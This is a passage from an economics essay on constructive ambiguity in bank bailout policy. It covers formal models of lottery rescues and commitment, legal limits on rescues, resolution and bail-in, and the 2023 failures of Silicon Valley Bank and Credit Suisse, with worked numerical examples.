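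The lottery is therefore time-inconsistent too. An authority that could give up those 20 because of a draw could also give them up because of a promise, and would not need the draw. The lottery does make the temptation less frequent, since the authority has to refuse only 42 of every hundred failing firms. It also shortens the time needed to recover the 20 after a refusal, because society loses about 1.08 a year less when owners trust the lottery than when they expect a certain rescue. If overriding the draw would lose that trust, the authority recovers the 20 in about 18 years, compared with 40 under a ban, but that is still longer than most officials stay in office. It is also hard to imagine a finance minister telling a firm's employees that they had lost their jobs in a draw.

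Some public bodies do randomise and stick to it. Tax offices audit a random share of returns, and Goodfriend and Lacker think these offices keep doing so because they have learned that evasion grows when they stop. But a tax office makes many such decisions and publishes the share of returns it audits, so one more or one fewer audit hardly changes anyone's expectations. Central banks lend to failing firms so rarely that each decision affects what people expect.

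A single rescue can ruin the policy. Suppose owners are 90% sure that the authority follows a lottery with even odds and 10% sure that it always gives in. They put the chance of a rescue at 55% and choose the safe plan. Then the authority rescues a firm. A rescue is twice as likely from an authority that always gives in as from one that follows the lottery, so the owners now think it 18% likely that the authority always gives in. They raise their estimate of the chance of another rescue to 59% and switch to the risky plan, even though the authority may have followed the lottery faithfully. Goodfriend and Lacker warn that ambiguity can in this way make last-resort lending more prone to expand, because markets expect more lending whenever a central bank lends in a situation where it had not lent before.

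Vagueness works better for private banks than for central banks. A firm that pays for a line of credit can borrow up to an agreed limit at short notice, but the contract usually lets the bank stop lending after any "materially adverse change" in the firm's finances, a phrase with no exact definition. The vague clause works because the bank's own money is at risk, so it wants to refuse after bad news. A central bank has no financial reason to refuse, because it takes good collateral and gets its money back even if the borrower fails, leaving any loss with the deposit insurer or the taxpayer.

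Bank of New England failed in January 1991, eight months after Corrigan's testimony. Goodfriend and Lacker describe how, after its mortgage loans from the mid-1980s went bad, the bank borrowed from the Federal Reserve against its assets and obtained deposits from the Treasury, which helped it pay uninsured depositors who were leaving. When regulators finally closed it, the deposit insurer expected to lose about $2 billion. A review that Freixas cites found that between 1985 and 1991 the Federal Reserve often lent to institutions that later failed.

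In 2008 central banks gave up most of their remaining ambiguity. Lacker (2024) reports in *Last-Resort Lending* that Federal Reserve lending averaged less than $250 million a day in the five years before August 2007 and peaked at over $400 billion in October 2008. Nijskens (2012) writes in *Bank Risk, Bailouts and Ambiguity* that from 2009 the European Central Bank met every request for funds in its regular lending operations, and that in December 2011 and February 2012 it lent for three years at a time. The heads of both central banks said openly that they were ready to help. Much of this lending was to banks in general, as Bagehot advised, and a central bank can do that while remaining vague about individual failures. But Nijskens points out that the support also reached less important banks, which would not have needed rescuing if they had been in trouble alone.

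### Authorities that can bind themselves

Two well-known defences of constructive ambiguity assume that the authority can keep to the lottery. Freixas compares an authority that can bind itself with one that cannot. The one that cannot waits for a bank to fail, weighs the costs and benefits, and then either rescues or liquidates it, so chance plays no part in the decision. Banks foresee the decision and arrange their funding to get as much as possible out of a rescue.

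An authority that can bind itself also considers how its policy will affect banks' borrowing costs. Freixas finds that its best policy is either to rescue a bank for certain or to use a *mixed strategy*, choosing at random with fixed odds. Never rescuing anyone is always worse than a suitable mixed strategy, just as the believed ban is worse than the best lottery in the example.

The mixed strategy in his model applies only to banks with the right amount of uninsured debt. Suppose a bank owes 100 and its assets are worth 80. The deposit insurer must protect insured depositors whether or not the bank is rescued, so a rescue adds only the loss that uninsured creditors would otherwise bear to the public cost. If they hold 10 of the debt, a rescue adds 2. If they hold 60, it adds 12. Freixas therefore makes support conditional on a low level of uninsured debt, and even banks that meet the condition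 are rescued only with some probability. The conclusion is the same if bank managers are inclined to gamble, but it can reverse if the main danger is that lenders fail to monitor the bank. Support may then require a sufficiently high level of uninsured debt, presumably because more lenders then have a reason to monitor the bank.

To set the condition, an authority would have to know which of these dangers was greater. It would also have to publish the condition, since banks cannot adjust their debt to a rule they do not know. Freixas thus defends a public rule under which the final decision is random, whereas Corrigan, who did not believe in set procedures, had something much vaguer in mind.

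Freixas makes an exception for banks whose failure would do too much damage, and says the authority should always rescue them. Similarly, in the example, if a collapse cost society more than 82 instead of 30, a certain rescue would be better than even the best lottery, because the rare collapses the lottery allows would cost more than the extra risks owners take when rescue is certain. So the case for ambiguity is weakest for the large institutions for which Corrigan especially recommended it.

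Eijffinger and Nijskens (2012), in *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity*, study one bank and one regulator over two periods. In each period the bank decides how much of its owners' money (capital) to use and how much cash to keep, and the regulator sets a policy for emergency loans. Then a random share of the depositors withdraw. No other bank will lend, so if the cash runs out the bank must ask the regulator for help. Never helping would be too costly to be credible, and always helping would encourage the bank to keep too little cash, so the regulator helps with some probability in between. The bank responds by holding more capital and cash than the rules require, unless these are too expensive.

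This result rests on the strong assumption that the regulator has what Nijskens calls a "commitment technology", meaning a legally binding mandate and enough accountability and credibility to keep to its chosen odds of a rescue. The model rules out a promise never to help because nobody would believe it, but it assumes people can believe a promise to refuse some of the time. When the random draw goes against a bank, though, refusing to help does just as much harm as it would under a ban on bailouts.

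Accountability would also be hard to enforce. Parliament can tell from a single rescue that an authority has broken a ban, but not that it has overridden a lottery. An authority that followed odds of 58% would still rescue five firms in a row about 7% of the time. Failures are so rare under the safe plan that an authority could override the draw for decades before anyone could show that it had done so.

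Eijffinger and Nijskens also find that a regulator that worries more about bank failure will rescue banks more often, and they conclude that ambiguity does not entirely remove the tendency to be too lenient. This tendency is dangerous in the example because the owners switch plans at 58% however much the authority fears a collapse, and a fearful authority can easily go past that point.

More encouragingly, they also find that if the regulator charges a fixed penalty for its help, the bank holds more capital and cash, and the regulator can rescue it more often. In the example, too, a penalty provides much of the deterrence that the lottery was supposed to provide. Cutting the owners' retained value from 8 to 6 raises the threshold to 78%, so the authority has to refuse only 22 of every 100 failing firms, and the cost of the best lottery falls from 0.92 to 0.72.

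### Delay that needs no promise

Unlike these models, in which banks are uncertain about the authority, *Uncertainty as Commitment* (Nosal and Ordoñez, 2013) assumes that the authority is itself uncertain. When the first bank runs out of cash, officials cannot tell whether the trouble is isolated or general. If it is isolated, a healthy bank can take over the failing one without public money. If it is general, only the government can help. Officials who step in too early waste public money on a bank that a competitor would have bought. They also help by offering cheap loans to every bank, so healthy banks borrow too and spend the money on expansion that is not worth its cost. It can therefore be better to let the first bank fail and see what happens to the others.

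Let *w* be the probability, once the first bank is in distress, that the trouble is general. Let *y* be society's gain when a healthy bank takes over a failing one, *x* its gain from a public rescue, and *h* the waste when public money reaches a healthy bank. The authority waits if

*w* < 1 − *x* / (*y* + *h*).

In the example, a rescue gains 20, and a takeover that avoided the whole cost of a collapse would gain 30. If we ignore *h*, the authority therefore waits as long as *w* is below one third. Suppose two firms in unrelated industries both follow the safe plan. When one fails, there is a 5% chance that the other is failing too, so the authority waits.

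Waiting gives banks a reason to hold more cash beforehand. In a general crisis, the first bank to run out of cash fails, and the second gets help because the authority now knows the crisis is general. If two banks keep the same small reserve, each has an even chance of running out first. A bank that adds a tiny amount to its reserve is sure to come second, which is worth 4 to its owners in a general crisis if the retained value is 8. The other bank then has the same reason to add a little more, and both keep raising their reserves until they hold enough cash to get through a crisis without help. Nosal and Ordoñez call this *strategic restraint*. In the simplest version of their model, it leads to the same result as a ban on bailouts that banks believe, and the government never has to rescue anyone.

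The authority never makes a promise. It lets the first bank fail because, given what it knows then, waiting is the better choice. It can therefore deter banks without a randomising device or a binding mandate, whereas every other defence of ambiguity requires at least one of them.

But the authority has to remain unsure whether the first bank's trouble is isolated or part of a general crisis. If officials think from the start that a general crisis is likely, they help the first bank at once. Banks that foresee this hold no spare cash, since even isolated trouble will bring help. The same may happen if one bank's failure can bring down another, because letting the first bank fail is then more dangerous.

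Financial innovation can also remove the uncertainty. When banks sell each other shares in their loans, a bank in isolated trouble receives cash from its healthy partners and lasts longer than it would in a general crisis. Officials can then infer the kind of crisis from when the bank runs out of cash. In the basic model, even a little risk-sharing reveals the kind of crisis and ends the restraint. If banks' cash also varies by chance, the timing is a less reliable signal, and the mechanism still works with a moderate amount of risk-sharing.

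However, a bank adds to its reserve to improve its place in the queue, and it gains less from this the more luck decides the order. Nosal and Ordoñez find that banks then show only partial restraint, and none if luck plays a large enough role. They also find that an authority is more willing to wait when there are many banks, because one of them is more likely to be healthy enough to take over a failing one. That helps, but luck matters more in a large group. If ten banks are in trouble and the authority lets only the first one fail, a bank that cannot influence the order has a 90% chance of a rescue.

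Healthy banks can also undermine constructive ambiguity by revealing whether a crisis is general. If they can take over a failing bank before the authority decides whether to rescue it, and would profit most from doing so, they will always buy a bank whose trouble is isolated. The authority then knows that a bank nobody buys is part of a general crisis, and rescues it. If healthy banks would profit more from cheap public loans, they may deliberately not buy, so that the authority fears a general crisis and starts lending. The authority then can't tell whether the trouble is isolated or general, so constructive ambiguity still works.

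Two assumptions seem especially fragile. The first is that banks choose how much cash to hold but not how similar their risks are. If banks moved into the same industry, as Acharya and Yorulmazer expect, they would raise *w* from 5% to 100% and get an immediate rescue. The second is that the authority must save a bank completely or not at all. If it could keep the first bank in trouble alive with a small loan while it found out more, no bank would be punished for being first. Nosal and Ordoñez think this assumption is realistic for banks that rely heavily on overnight borrowing, and less so for airlines or car companies. But a lender of last resort exists to make short-term loans to banks that nobody else will fund.

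The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. Nosal and Ordoñez attribute the decision to let Lehman Brothers fail in part to uncertainty about the underlying problem and to the hope that markets would recover by themselves. But Bear Stearns had received help six months earlier, so the first firm to get into trouble was not the one treated worst. Uncertainty can also lead to a rescue, because officials who do not know how bad things are will often not want to risk letting a bank fail. This happened in 1984, when Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, was failing. The deposit insurer's staff estimated from "sparse numbers" that its collapse might threaten more than 2,000 other banks, and the authorities saved it.

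### Bankers and depositors who fear different things

Doubt about rescues can also stop useful lending. In Vinogradov's model, depositors can buy a safe asset or lend to banks, and only banks can invest in a risky project that is worth more on average. Bankers bear part of the loss if their bank fails, and their share can depend on whether the regulator liquidates or rescues the bank.

Suppose the project gains 20% four times in five and loses 30% otherwise, for an average gain of 10%. Government bonds pay 4%. If the bank fails and the regulator liquidates it, depositors share what is left and the bankers pay a penalty equal to half the depositors' shortfall. If the regulator rescues the bank, depositors get everything they are owed and the bankers pay a penalty equal to the whole shortfall.

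| What people expect if the bank fails | Lowest rate depositors accept | Highest rate bankers can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Certain liquidation | 12.5% | 14.4% |
| Certain rescue | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| Each side expects what it fears most | 12.5% | 10.0% |

The project gets its money under either policy if everyone knows which one applies, and under any published odds between these extremes. But if the regulator leaves the odds open and everyone prepares for the worst, depositors prepare for liquidation and bankers for a rescue, which brings them a heavier penalty. Depositors then want more interest than bankers will pay, so the money goes into government bonds. Both sides have the same information and are equally pessimistic, and they disagree only because the worst outcome is different for each.

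Vinogradov finds that this can happen only when investment is risky enough, so ambiguity is most harmful in a crisis. He offered the model to explain why so little of the money that central banks supplied after 2008 reached the wider economy. Weak borrowers and banks short of capital could also explain that, so we cannot tell from the episode how much harm the ambiguity did.

A defender of ambiguity can reply that Vinogradov's model includes only its drawbacks, because it leaves out moral hazard. A full comparison would weigh the lost investment against the recklessness that a clear promise of rescue might encourage. Vinogradov proposes reducing the penalties on bankers or tying rescues to something everybody can observe, such as an economic indicator. An indicator would give depositors and bankers the same odds of a rescue without making any individual rescue certain. But an authority would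 be tempted to ignore an unwelcome indicator, just as it would ignore an unwelcome spin of a wheel.

Bosma (2011), in *Communicating Bailout Policy and Risk Taking in the Banking Industry*, examines how precise a regulator should be about its bailout plans. A bank that hears an unclear message has to interpret it and guess how other banks have interpreted it. That guess matters if the authority helps only when many banks fail together. A bank that thinks the message means "no rescue" may still take the risk if it expects the others to read it as "rescue". Bosma finds that a regulator can use higher capital requirements in place of vagueness to keep risk-taking at a given level. This suggests that ambiguity is partly a substitute for regulation, and that a regulator with strict capital rules can be clearer about its plans.

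### Runs, giants and favours

Uncertainty about a rescue makes owners careful before a crisis, but it can also frighten creditors once a crisis begins. Suppose a lender has a dollar in a firm that is about to fail, believes a rescue is 58% likely and expects to lose everything without one. Staying is worth 58 cents to the lender, while leaving at once is worth a dollar. If the firm is insolvent, a run may do some good by closing it sooner. But doubt about a rescue can also cause the failure of a bank that would have survived without a panic. This is why Bagehot wanted the Bank of England to announce its policy.

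Lenders can also respond to uncertainty about a bailout by lending for shorter periods. Goodfriend and Lacker describe "hot money", short-term investments held by investors who rely on the central bank to fund a quick exit and who withdraw as soon as they doubt that it will. Constructive ambiguity should make lenders charge more for risk, but many will find it easier to lend money they can withdraw overnight. This makes the firm more fragile and a refusal to rescue it more damaging.

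An authority could limit the damage by reassuring depositors and leaving only the owners and long-term creditors in doubt. The US authorities ended up close to this at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The drawback is that depositors no longer exert market discipline.

Creditors are also more confident of a rescue for some firms than for others. If they are certain that the authority will save the largest firm, that firm can borrow at 4%, the same rate as government bonds. A smaller firm following the same safe plan has to pay about 6.2% if its creditors think a rescue is 58% likely. The smaller firm therefore starts at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with how well its owners run it.

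This can make the smaller firm take more risk. *Banks without Parachutes* finds that a bailout policy always increases risk-taking at the banks it does not protect. The protected bank expands and competes harder for deposits, which reduces its rivals' profits and leaves them with less to lose. Nosal and Ordoñez reach a similar conclusion through a different mechanism. If one bank is so large that no competitor could take it over, the authority has to rescue it even when it fails first, so the bank holds no spare cash. The smaller banks then need only slightly more cash than the large bank to avoid failing first, so its presence acts as what Nosal and Ordoñez call a "shield" for the smaller banks' risk-taking.

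Finally, ambiguity gives officials wide discretion. An official who rescues a friend's bank and refuses a stranger's can say that every case is different, and under a vague policy nobody can prove otherwise. This risk should be taken seriously because Faccio and colleagues found that politically connected companies were more likely to get bailouts. Goodfriend and Lacker note that outsiders find it hard to challenge a central bank's judgement even afterwards, because they would have to show that markets would have stayed calm if it had refused to lend.

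Enoch's answer is for the authority to be vague before a rescue and open afterwards, so that others can review whether the help was proper. Goodhart and Lastra's proposal to publish last-resort loans after a delay would allow such a review without alarming depositors during the crisis. Publication would expose favouritism and might discourage some of it. But each published case also helps banks work out which firms the authority rescues, so fuller disclosure leaves less ambiguity about future decisions.

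## Laws that restrict rescue and procedures that make failure bearable

A legislature can try to prevent rescues by forbidding them or narrowing the authority's power to carry them out. It can also give the authority a less harmful way to let a firm fail, so that the authority has less reason to want a rescue. In the rescue game, where a collapse costs 30 and a rescue costs 10, a better procedure for failure lowers the cost of a collapse. A ban changes neither cost and works only if officials cannot get around it.

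### Limits on the Federal Reserve

Until 2010 the Federal Reserve could lend to almost any company in "unusual and exigent circumstances". It used this power to save AIG in 2008, although Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, later testified that "we very, very much did not want to make the loan" (quoted in Money and Banking's *Ending Too Big to Fail*). The Dodd-Frank Act now limits emergency loans to programmes with "broad-based eligibility" that the Treasury Secretary has approved in advance. The Fed may not lend to insolvent firms or design a programme to help one particular company avoid bankruptcy.

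These limits rule out another loan like the one to AIG, but they do not cover the Fed's ordinary loans to banks. "Broad-based" is also a loose term, since under the Fed's 2015 rule a programme can qualify if five firms are eligible. As in Farhi and Tirole's model, firms have a reason to get into trouble together, because a broad-based programme may save a firm that could not get an emergency loan alone.

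Congress can also change the law within days. On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives voted down the $700 billion TARP bill, and American share prices fell by almost 9%. Four days later the House passed a revised version. The Treasury had just used its currency stabilisation fund to guarantee money market funds, and the Act barred it from doing so again. When the pandemic caused a new panic in March 2020, Congress suspended that ban the same month. Money and Banking concludes that a legal ban on bailouts is not credible, because a government in a crisis will change the law if it has to.

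Lenders to a single medium-sized company still have reason to take the ban seriously, because Congress is unlikely to pass an emergency Act to save the company. The ban is least believable when many firms fail at once, as is a promise backed by concern for reputation.

### The European Union's no-bailout clause

Governments have also tried to bind themselves not to rescue one another. Under Article 125 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, neither the Union nor a member state may "be liable for or assume the commitments" of another member's government. Without such a rule, countries that share a currency might borrow too much and leave their neighbours to pay. Lenders who expected neighbours to pay would charge all the countries the same interest rate.

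In May 2010, when Greece could no longer borrow at a rate it could afford, the other euro governments agreed to lend it €80 billion alongside €30 billion from the International Monetary Fund. They reasoned that they were not taking on Greece's debts by lending to it, since Greece would still owe all the money, but to different lenders. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning in *Pringle*, a case about the euro area's permanent rescue fund. It held that governments may help a member that stays responsible for its own debts, on conditions that push it towards a sound budget. By then, governments had agreed to add a sentence to the treaty that allows such a fund where it is "indispensable to safeguard the stability of the euro area as a whole". The added sentence permits a rescue in the same circumstances that most tempt governments to attempt one.

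The distinction between lending to Greece and taking over its debts made little difference to many of Greece's creditors. The official loans helped Greece repay bonds that fell due in 2010 and 2011, but creditors who still held bonds in March 2012 had to accept new ones with less than half the face value. The clause affected the terms of the rescue more than whether it happened. Harsh conditions reduce what a rescued government keeps (its equivalent of *R*), so they may discourage overborrowing even though lenders know that help will come.

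### What a perfect ban would do

*Bailouts and Financial Fragility* (Keister, 2010) shows that a ban on bailouts could lower welfare and make runs more likely, even if the law had no gaps and no legislature could repeal it.

His argument starts with the insurance that banks provide to depositors, who do not know in advance which of them will need cash early. The bank pays those who withdraw early slightly more than their share of what its assets would fetch at that point, which it can afford as long as the others wait. If everybody asks for money at once, those at the back of the queue get less. Some depositors will already have withdrawn their money before the bank or the government notices the run.

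Suppose 100 people deposit 1 each, and money left in the bank earns 5%, the return in Keister's numerical example. The bank pays 1.02 to anyone who withdraws early. In a run, 40 people withdraw before anyone notices, which leaves 59.2 for the other 60. Half of these need cash now, and the bank pays them about 1.008 each. The remaining 29 or so grows by 5% and gives each of the 30 patient depositors 1.014. A patient depositor who expects this will join the run and take 1.02. If the government adds 0.5 from its budget, waiting pays 1.022, so the patient depositors stay and the run does not start.

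The rescue money acts as insurance for depositors. In a crisis, an extra dollar does more good for the depositors left behind than it would in the government's other programmes, so even a government that could plan everything in advance would choose to spend some public money on them. A ban on rescues removes this insurance and makes each depositor quicker to withdraw.

Banks can respond to a ban by promising less. The bank in the example would be safe from a run without public help if it paid depositors who withdraw early no more than about 1.016. But this gives less protection to people who need cash early, and the bank has little reason to do it if a crisis seems unlikely. Depositors decide whether to run after the crisis has begun, so its earlier probability no longer matters to them. A ban is therefore most likely to cause runs where crises are rare. In Keister's numerical example, a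 ban makes the system more fragile when the probability of a crisis is below about 3%. If the official response is fairly slow, the ban lowers welfare when that probability is below about 3.5%, but above that it is better than leaving officials free to decide.

Keister does not claim that free discretion works well. Officials who want to treat all remaining depositors equally will give more money to the banks that have paid out most. A bank that pays 0.01 more than the others to each of its 40 early leavers can expect 0.40 more in rescue money. Banks should choose the early payment *c* so that

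*u*′(*c*) = (1 − *q*)*k*₀ + *qk*₁,

where *u*′(*c*) is the value to a depositor of a slightly larger early payment, *q* is the probability of a run, and *k*₀ and *k*₁ are the values of a dollar still in the bank in calm times and in a run. A bank that expects a bailout leaves out the last term, because others will make up for the missing dollar. It therefore promises too much. A bank under a ban includes the term, but without public help *k*₁ is higher than it needs to be, so the bank promises too little.

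Keister proposes to allow bailouts and tax short-term debt. If *θ* is the share of depositors who withdraw before anyone notices the run, the right tax on each dollar of early payments is

*θqk*₁ / ((1 − *q*)*k*₀).

With *θ* at 40% and *q* at 3%, this comes to about 1.2%, or somewhat more if a dollar is worth much more during a run. The tax makes each bank bear the cost that its promises impose on others. In the model, it leads to the best outcome a planner could achieve, even if its revenue does not cover the bailouts.

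This case against a ban depends on the kind of crisis. In Keister's model, banks have only one investment to choose from, so none can take the risky plan, and officials distribute rescue money impartially. If banks mostly fail because of bad loans, as Correia and colleagues found for the period before deposit insurance, a ban prevents more harm than the model implies. Keister also recognises that banks would invent new kinds of debt to escape the tax. Still, even a small increase in runs could cancel the benefit of a ban. In the rescue game, a credible ban costs society 1.5 because a careful firm fails once in 20 years. If nervous creditors made it fail once in 15 years, the cost would be 2.0, the same as under a guaranteed rescue.

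### When a threat makes creditors pay

An authority may want the power to refuse a rescue so that it can bargain with the failing firm's creditors. *Bail-Ins and Bailouts* (Bernard, Capponi and Stiglitz, 2022) models this bargaining among banks that have lent to one another. A regulator asks some of the healthy banks to contribute to a rescue, and each accepts or refuses. If any refuse, the regulator can cover the shortfall with public money, pay for the whole rescue itself or abandon the rescue. It cannot commit to any of these choices in advance.

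The regulator's threat to let the firm fail is credible only if failure would cost society no more than a public bailout. Otherwise, the banks know that the regulator will pay whether or not they agree to contribute, so none of them contributes. In the rescue game, failure costs 30 and a rescue costs 10, so the creditors would pay nothing.

Suppose that a rescue would cost 10 and a failure only 8, and that three creditors would lose 4, 2 and 1 from the failure. If the regulator asks only the first creditor to contribute, and asks for 4, the rescue will cost the public 6, which is less than the failure would. The creditor pays because the regulator would abandon the rescue without its money. If the regulator asked all three for everything they stood to lose, the first could refuse and still expect a rescue, because the other two would bring its cost down to 7. Bernard and colleagues find that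 the regulator should therefore ask only the most exposed banks, and only as many as it needs.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York encountered this kind of free-riding in 1998, when it arranged a private rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. It asked 16 of the fund's creditors to contribute. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers refused, and the other 14 provided the full $3.6 billion.

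How banks are connected also affects the credibility of the threat. If each bank borrows from many others, the banks can absorb a small loss between them, so the regulator can credibly refuse to help. After a large loss, the same connections spread the damage widely, and the threat loses its credibility. In a network with fewer links, the threat can become more credible as the loss grows. Creditors in such a network are also willing to contribute more, since each would bear more of the damage.

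Bernard and colleagues add that a regulator who could bind itself not to use a public bailout would obtain contributions even where refusing a rescue would cause society greater losses than a bailout. A ban would then reduce society's losses without anyone having to carry out the threat. Keister is less favourable to a ban because depositors in his model can run, whereas those in Bernard and colleagues' bargaining model cannot and gain from any rescue. Together, the two models suggest that an authority should threaten losses only to creditors who cannot withdraw their money, and protect those who can.

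### Resolution, living wills and bail-in

Most reforms since 2008 have tried to make that possible. In *resolution*, a legal procedure, an authority winds down or restructures a failing firm while its essential services continue. Ordinary bankruptcy is too slow for a bank, whose customers can leave within hours. Dodd-Frank allows the US deposit insurer to take over the parent company of a large financial group. The subsidiaries that hold accounts and make payments stay open, with temporary loans from the Treasury if necessary. This reduces the part of the 30 that comes from interrupted services and forced sales.

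A *living will* is a plan in which a firm explains how the authorities could wind it down. It shows them in advance which subsidiary runs payments and what that subsidiary needs to stay open, so they are less likely to choose a rescue merely because they do not know what effects a failure would have.

Officials also need money to cover the firm's losses. A *bail-in* imposes those losses on creditors by writing down their claims or converting them into shares. Since bondholders cannot withdraw their money as depositors can, regulators require the largest banks to issue long-term debt that can be bailed in. A 2016 US rule set the minimum for this debt and shareholders' money together at 18% of risk-weighted assets, according to Money and Banking's *Ending Too Big to Fail: Resolution Edition*.

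Lehman Brothers' finances show how a bail-in might have worked. Emily Kapur and John Taylor report in a Hoover Institution article that the bank had $20 billion of shareholders' money and $96 billion of long-term debt, against estimated losses of about $54 billion. They allow another $10 billion for the cost of the procedure. A bail-in would have left 20 + 96 − 54 − 10 = $52 billion of capital in a new company. The old shareholders would have lost everything, and the long-term lenders would have recovered 54 cents on the dollar instead of the 37 cents they received. Short-term creditors would have been paid in full and so had no reason to run. These figures assume that losses would not have grown once other investors saw what had happened to Lehman's lenders.

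If people expect a bail-in, *R* is zero and long-term lenders have a reason to charge for risk. The authority will choose a bail-in without having promised to, as long as resolving the firm costs society less than 10.

Kapur and Taylor doubt that the deposit insurer would follow its own plan, and want a judge with very little discretion to carry out the conversion over a weekend. Dodd-Frank lets the deposit insurer pay some creditors more than others, a power it could use to limit panic or to spare a favoured group. Money and Banking also sees advantages in a court but argues that a court could not replace the regulator. Foreign authorities might seize a failing bank's local assets if they had no American regulator to work with. Investors also would not believe in a procedure without temporary public funding, because they would expect the government to improvise a bailout when private money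 ran out.

Private lenders finance bankrupt companies, but on a much smaller scale than a giant bank would need. Total US lending of this kind peaked at $22.5 billion in 2009. In a general crisis, the usual lenders would be in trouble themselves or dependent on banks that were. Bail-ins also impose losses on bondholders, and those losses may weaken other institutions.

Suppose a rescue costs society 10 per firm and resolving one firm costs 8, but each additional firm resolved at the same time adds 1 to the cost of every resolution. The authority would resolve two firms at a cost of 9 each. If four failed together, each resolution would cost 11, so it would rescue them all. Owners would lose everything if their firm failed alone and keep 8 if it failed with three others, which is the incentive to herd that Acharya and Yorulmazer described. A resolution law can thus end rescues of single firms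 and still leave firms with a reason to fail together.

### March 2023 in the United States

The failures of March 2023 tested both kinds of law. US law normally requires the deposit insurer to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, so large depositors can lose money. A *systemic risk exception* lets the insurer choose another way if two thirds of its board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board recommend it, and the Treasury Secretary agrees after consulting the president. The two boards and the Secretary agreed within a weekend to use the exception for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, although requiring so many people to agree ought to make a rescue harder.

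The authorities had little time to consider alternatives. More than $40 billion had left Silicon Valley Bank by the end of 9 March, and customers were about to withdraw another $100 billion, according to *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. The bank had grown so fast that it had only recently become subject to resolution planning, and it lacked long-term debt that could have absorbed losses. Officials were less worried about its size than about other banks with similar businesses, whose uninsured depositors might run next.

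The deposit insurer used its resolution powers to set up temporary banks that kept services running. The law prevented a rescue of shareholders and unsecured creditors but not of uninsured depositors, who could run and had done so. The limits on the Fed's emergency lending did not prevent support either. The Fed met Dodd-Frank's requirement by offering new loans to banks in general, and it lent against the face value of their bonds even where the market price had fallen well below it.

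### Credit Suisse and the unused plan

Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks, was a fairer test of resolution because the authorities had prepared for months. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had valued the bank twice for a bail-in and worked through the legal details with American and British authorities. The plan was to wipe out the shareholders, replace the management and turn all the bail-in bonds into shares. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday 20 March with capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, a very high ratio, and access to 100 billion Swiss francs of state-backed loans.

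On Sunday the authorities instead announced a takeover by UBS, the other giant bank. The government guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first 5 billion, and the central bank provided up to 200 billion in new loans. The government also changed the law over the weekend, even faster than Congress had in 2008, by issuing an emergency decree that removed the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the deal.

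| | Owners | Bondholders | Depositors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank | Unprotected | Unprotected | Protected in full |
| Credit Suisse, prepared plan | Would have lost everything | Riskiest bonds wiped out, bail-in bonds turned into shares | Protected |
| Credit Suisse, actual takeover | Received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs | Riskiest bonds wiped out, bail-in bonds protected | Protected |

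Credit Suisse's shareholders kept some value, while holders of 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds, known as Additional Tier 1, lost everything. Investors normally expect shareholders to lose first. Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, said the approach had overturned that order, according to Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management*. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had lacked a sufficient legal basis for wiping out the bonds, and the regulator appealed. The plan prepared in advance would have made more creditors bear losses and used less public support.

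Swiss officials thought a takeover had the best chance of restoring confidence. They feared that converting more than 50 billion francs of debt into shares, days after several American banks had failed, would unsettle markets around the world. Customers might still have distrusted a Credit Suisse that had plenty of capital but the same damaged business. Lawyers had found a way to comply with US rules on issuing shares to American bondholders, but the US securities regulator could not confirm in advance that it was valid.

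The Financial Stability Board concludes that the episode supports the international framework, because the plan was ready and FINMA would have used it if the merger talks had failed. That is good evidence that officials can prepare a bail-in of a giant bank, but much weaker evidence that they will choose one. A resolution plan removes the temptation to rescue only if it looks better than every other option when officials must decide, and in this case a state-supported merger looked better.

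The public guarantee never paid out. Credit Suisse repaid the state-backed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the guarantee in August. But holders of the bail-in bonds escaped losses they had agreed to bear. Thirteen large investors interviewed that July said the market had expected a resolution in which these creditors would lose money. If so, the reforms had led creditors to expect a bail-in, and the authorities then gave them a reason to doubt that one was likely.

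### Reforms since 2023

In August 2023 US regulators proposed that all banks with at least $100 billion in assets, not just the very largest, should issue long-term debt that could absorb losses. Two years later they had not adopted the proposal. In June 2024 the deposit insurer completed a rule requiring banks of that size to submit fuller resolution plans. Such plans would help with the shortage of information officials faced at Silicon Valley Bank, but they would not stop uninsured depositors from running, and officials could still invoke the systemic risk exception in a run.

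Swiss lawmakers have concentrated on how much capital to require of UBS, which the takeover made even larger. The government wanted the bank to back the full value of its foreign subsidiaries with shareholders' money. The upper house voted 29 to 16 for 90% instead on 23 September 2026, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). A lower-house committee supported that figure by 13 votes to 12 on 24 November. UBS expects to need about $16 billion more capital if parliament approves the rule, according to Colliander's *Bakslag för UBS* (2026).

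The rule would make failure easier to manage because a parent company could sell a foreign subsidiary at a loss, or write it off, without using up much of the capital that protects its Swiss business. But Switzerland has no larger bank that could take over UBS. If UBS failed, the authorities would probably have to choose between nationalising it, finding a foreign buyer and carrying out the kind of bail-in they decided against in 2023.

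## Devices that reduce risk without a promise

The capital rule proposed for UBS would work even if nobody believed Swiss officials would let the bank fail, because it changes how the bank finances itself in calm years. Other devices limit a firm's size, make a rescue less attractive to its owners, or charge the firm in advance for a rescue. An authority that uses these devices can expect to rescue a firm when its collapse looks worse, and still give owners a reason to choose the safe plan.

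### Limits on debt and size

Resolution powers let a government rewrite a failing firm's contracts. Chari and Kehoe find that this gives better results than bailouts, but a government that cannot commit must also limit firms' debt and tax their size to reach the best outcome it can achieve. Even with resolution powers, the government acts after managers have chosen their effort, so managers face milder consequences than their contracts specify.

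A debt limit takes effect before a firm gets into trouble. A firm with less debt goes bankrupt less often and leaves smaller losses, so the government gains less by rescuing it. In a 2013 version of their paper, Chari and Kehoe conclude that limiting debt relative to a firm's value can remove the government's incentive to bail firms out.

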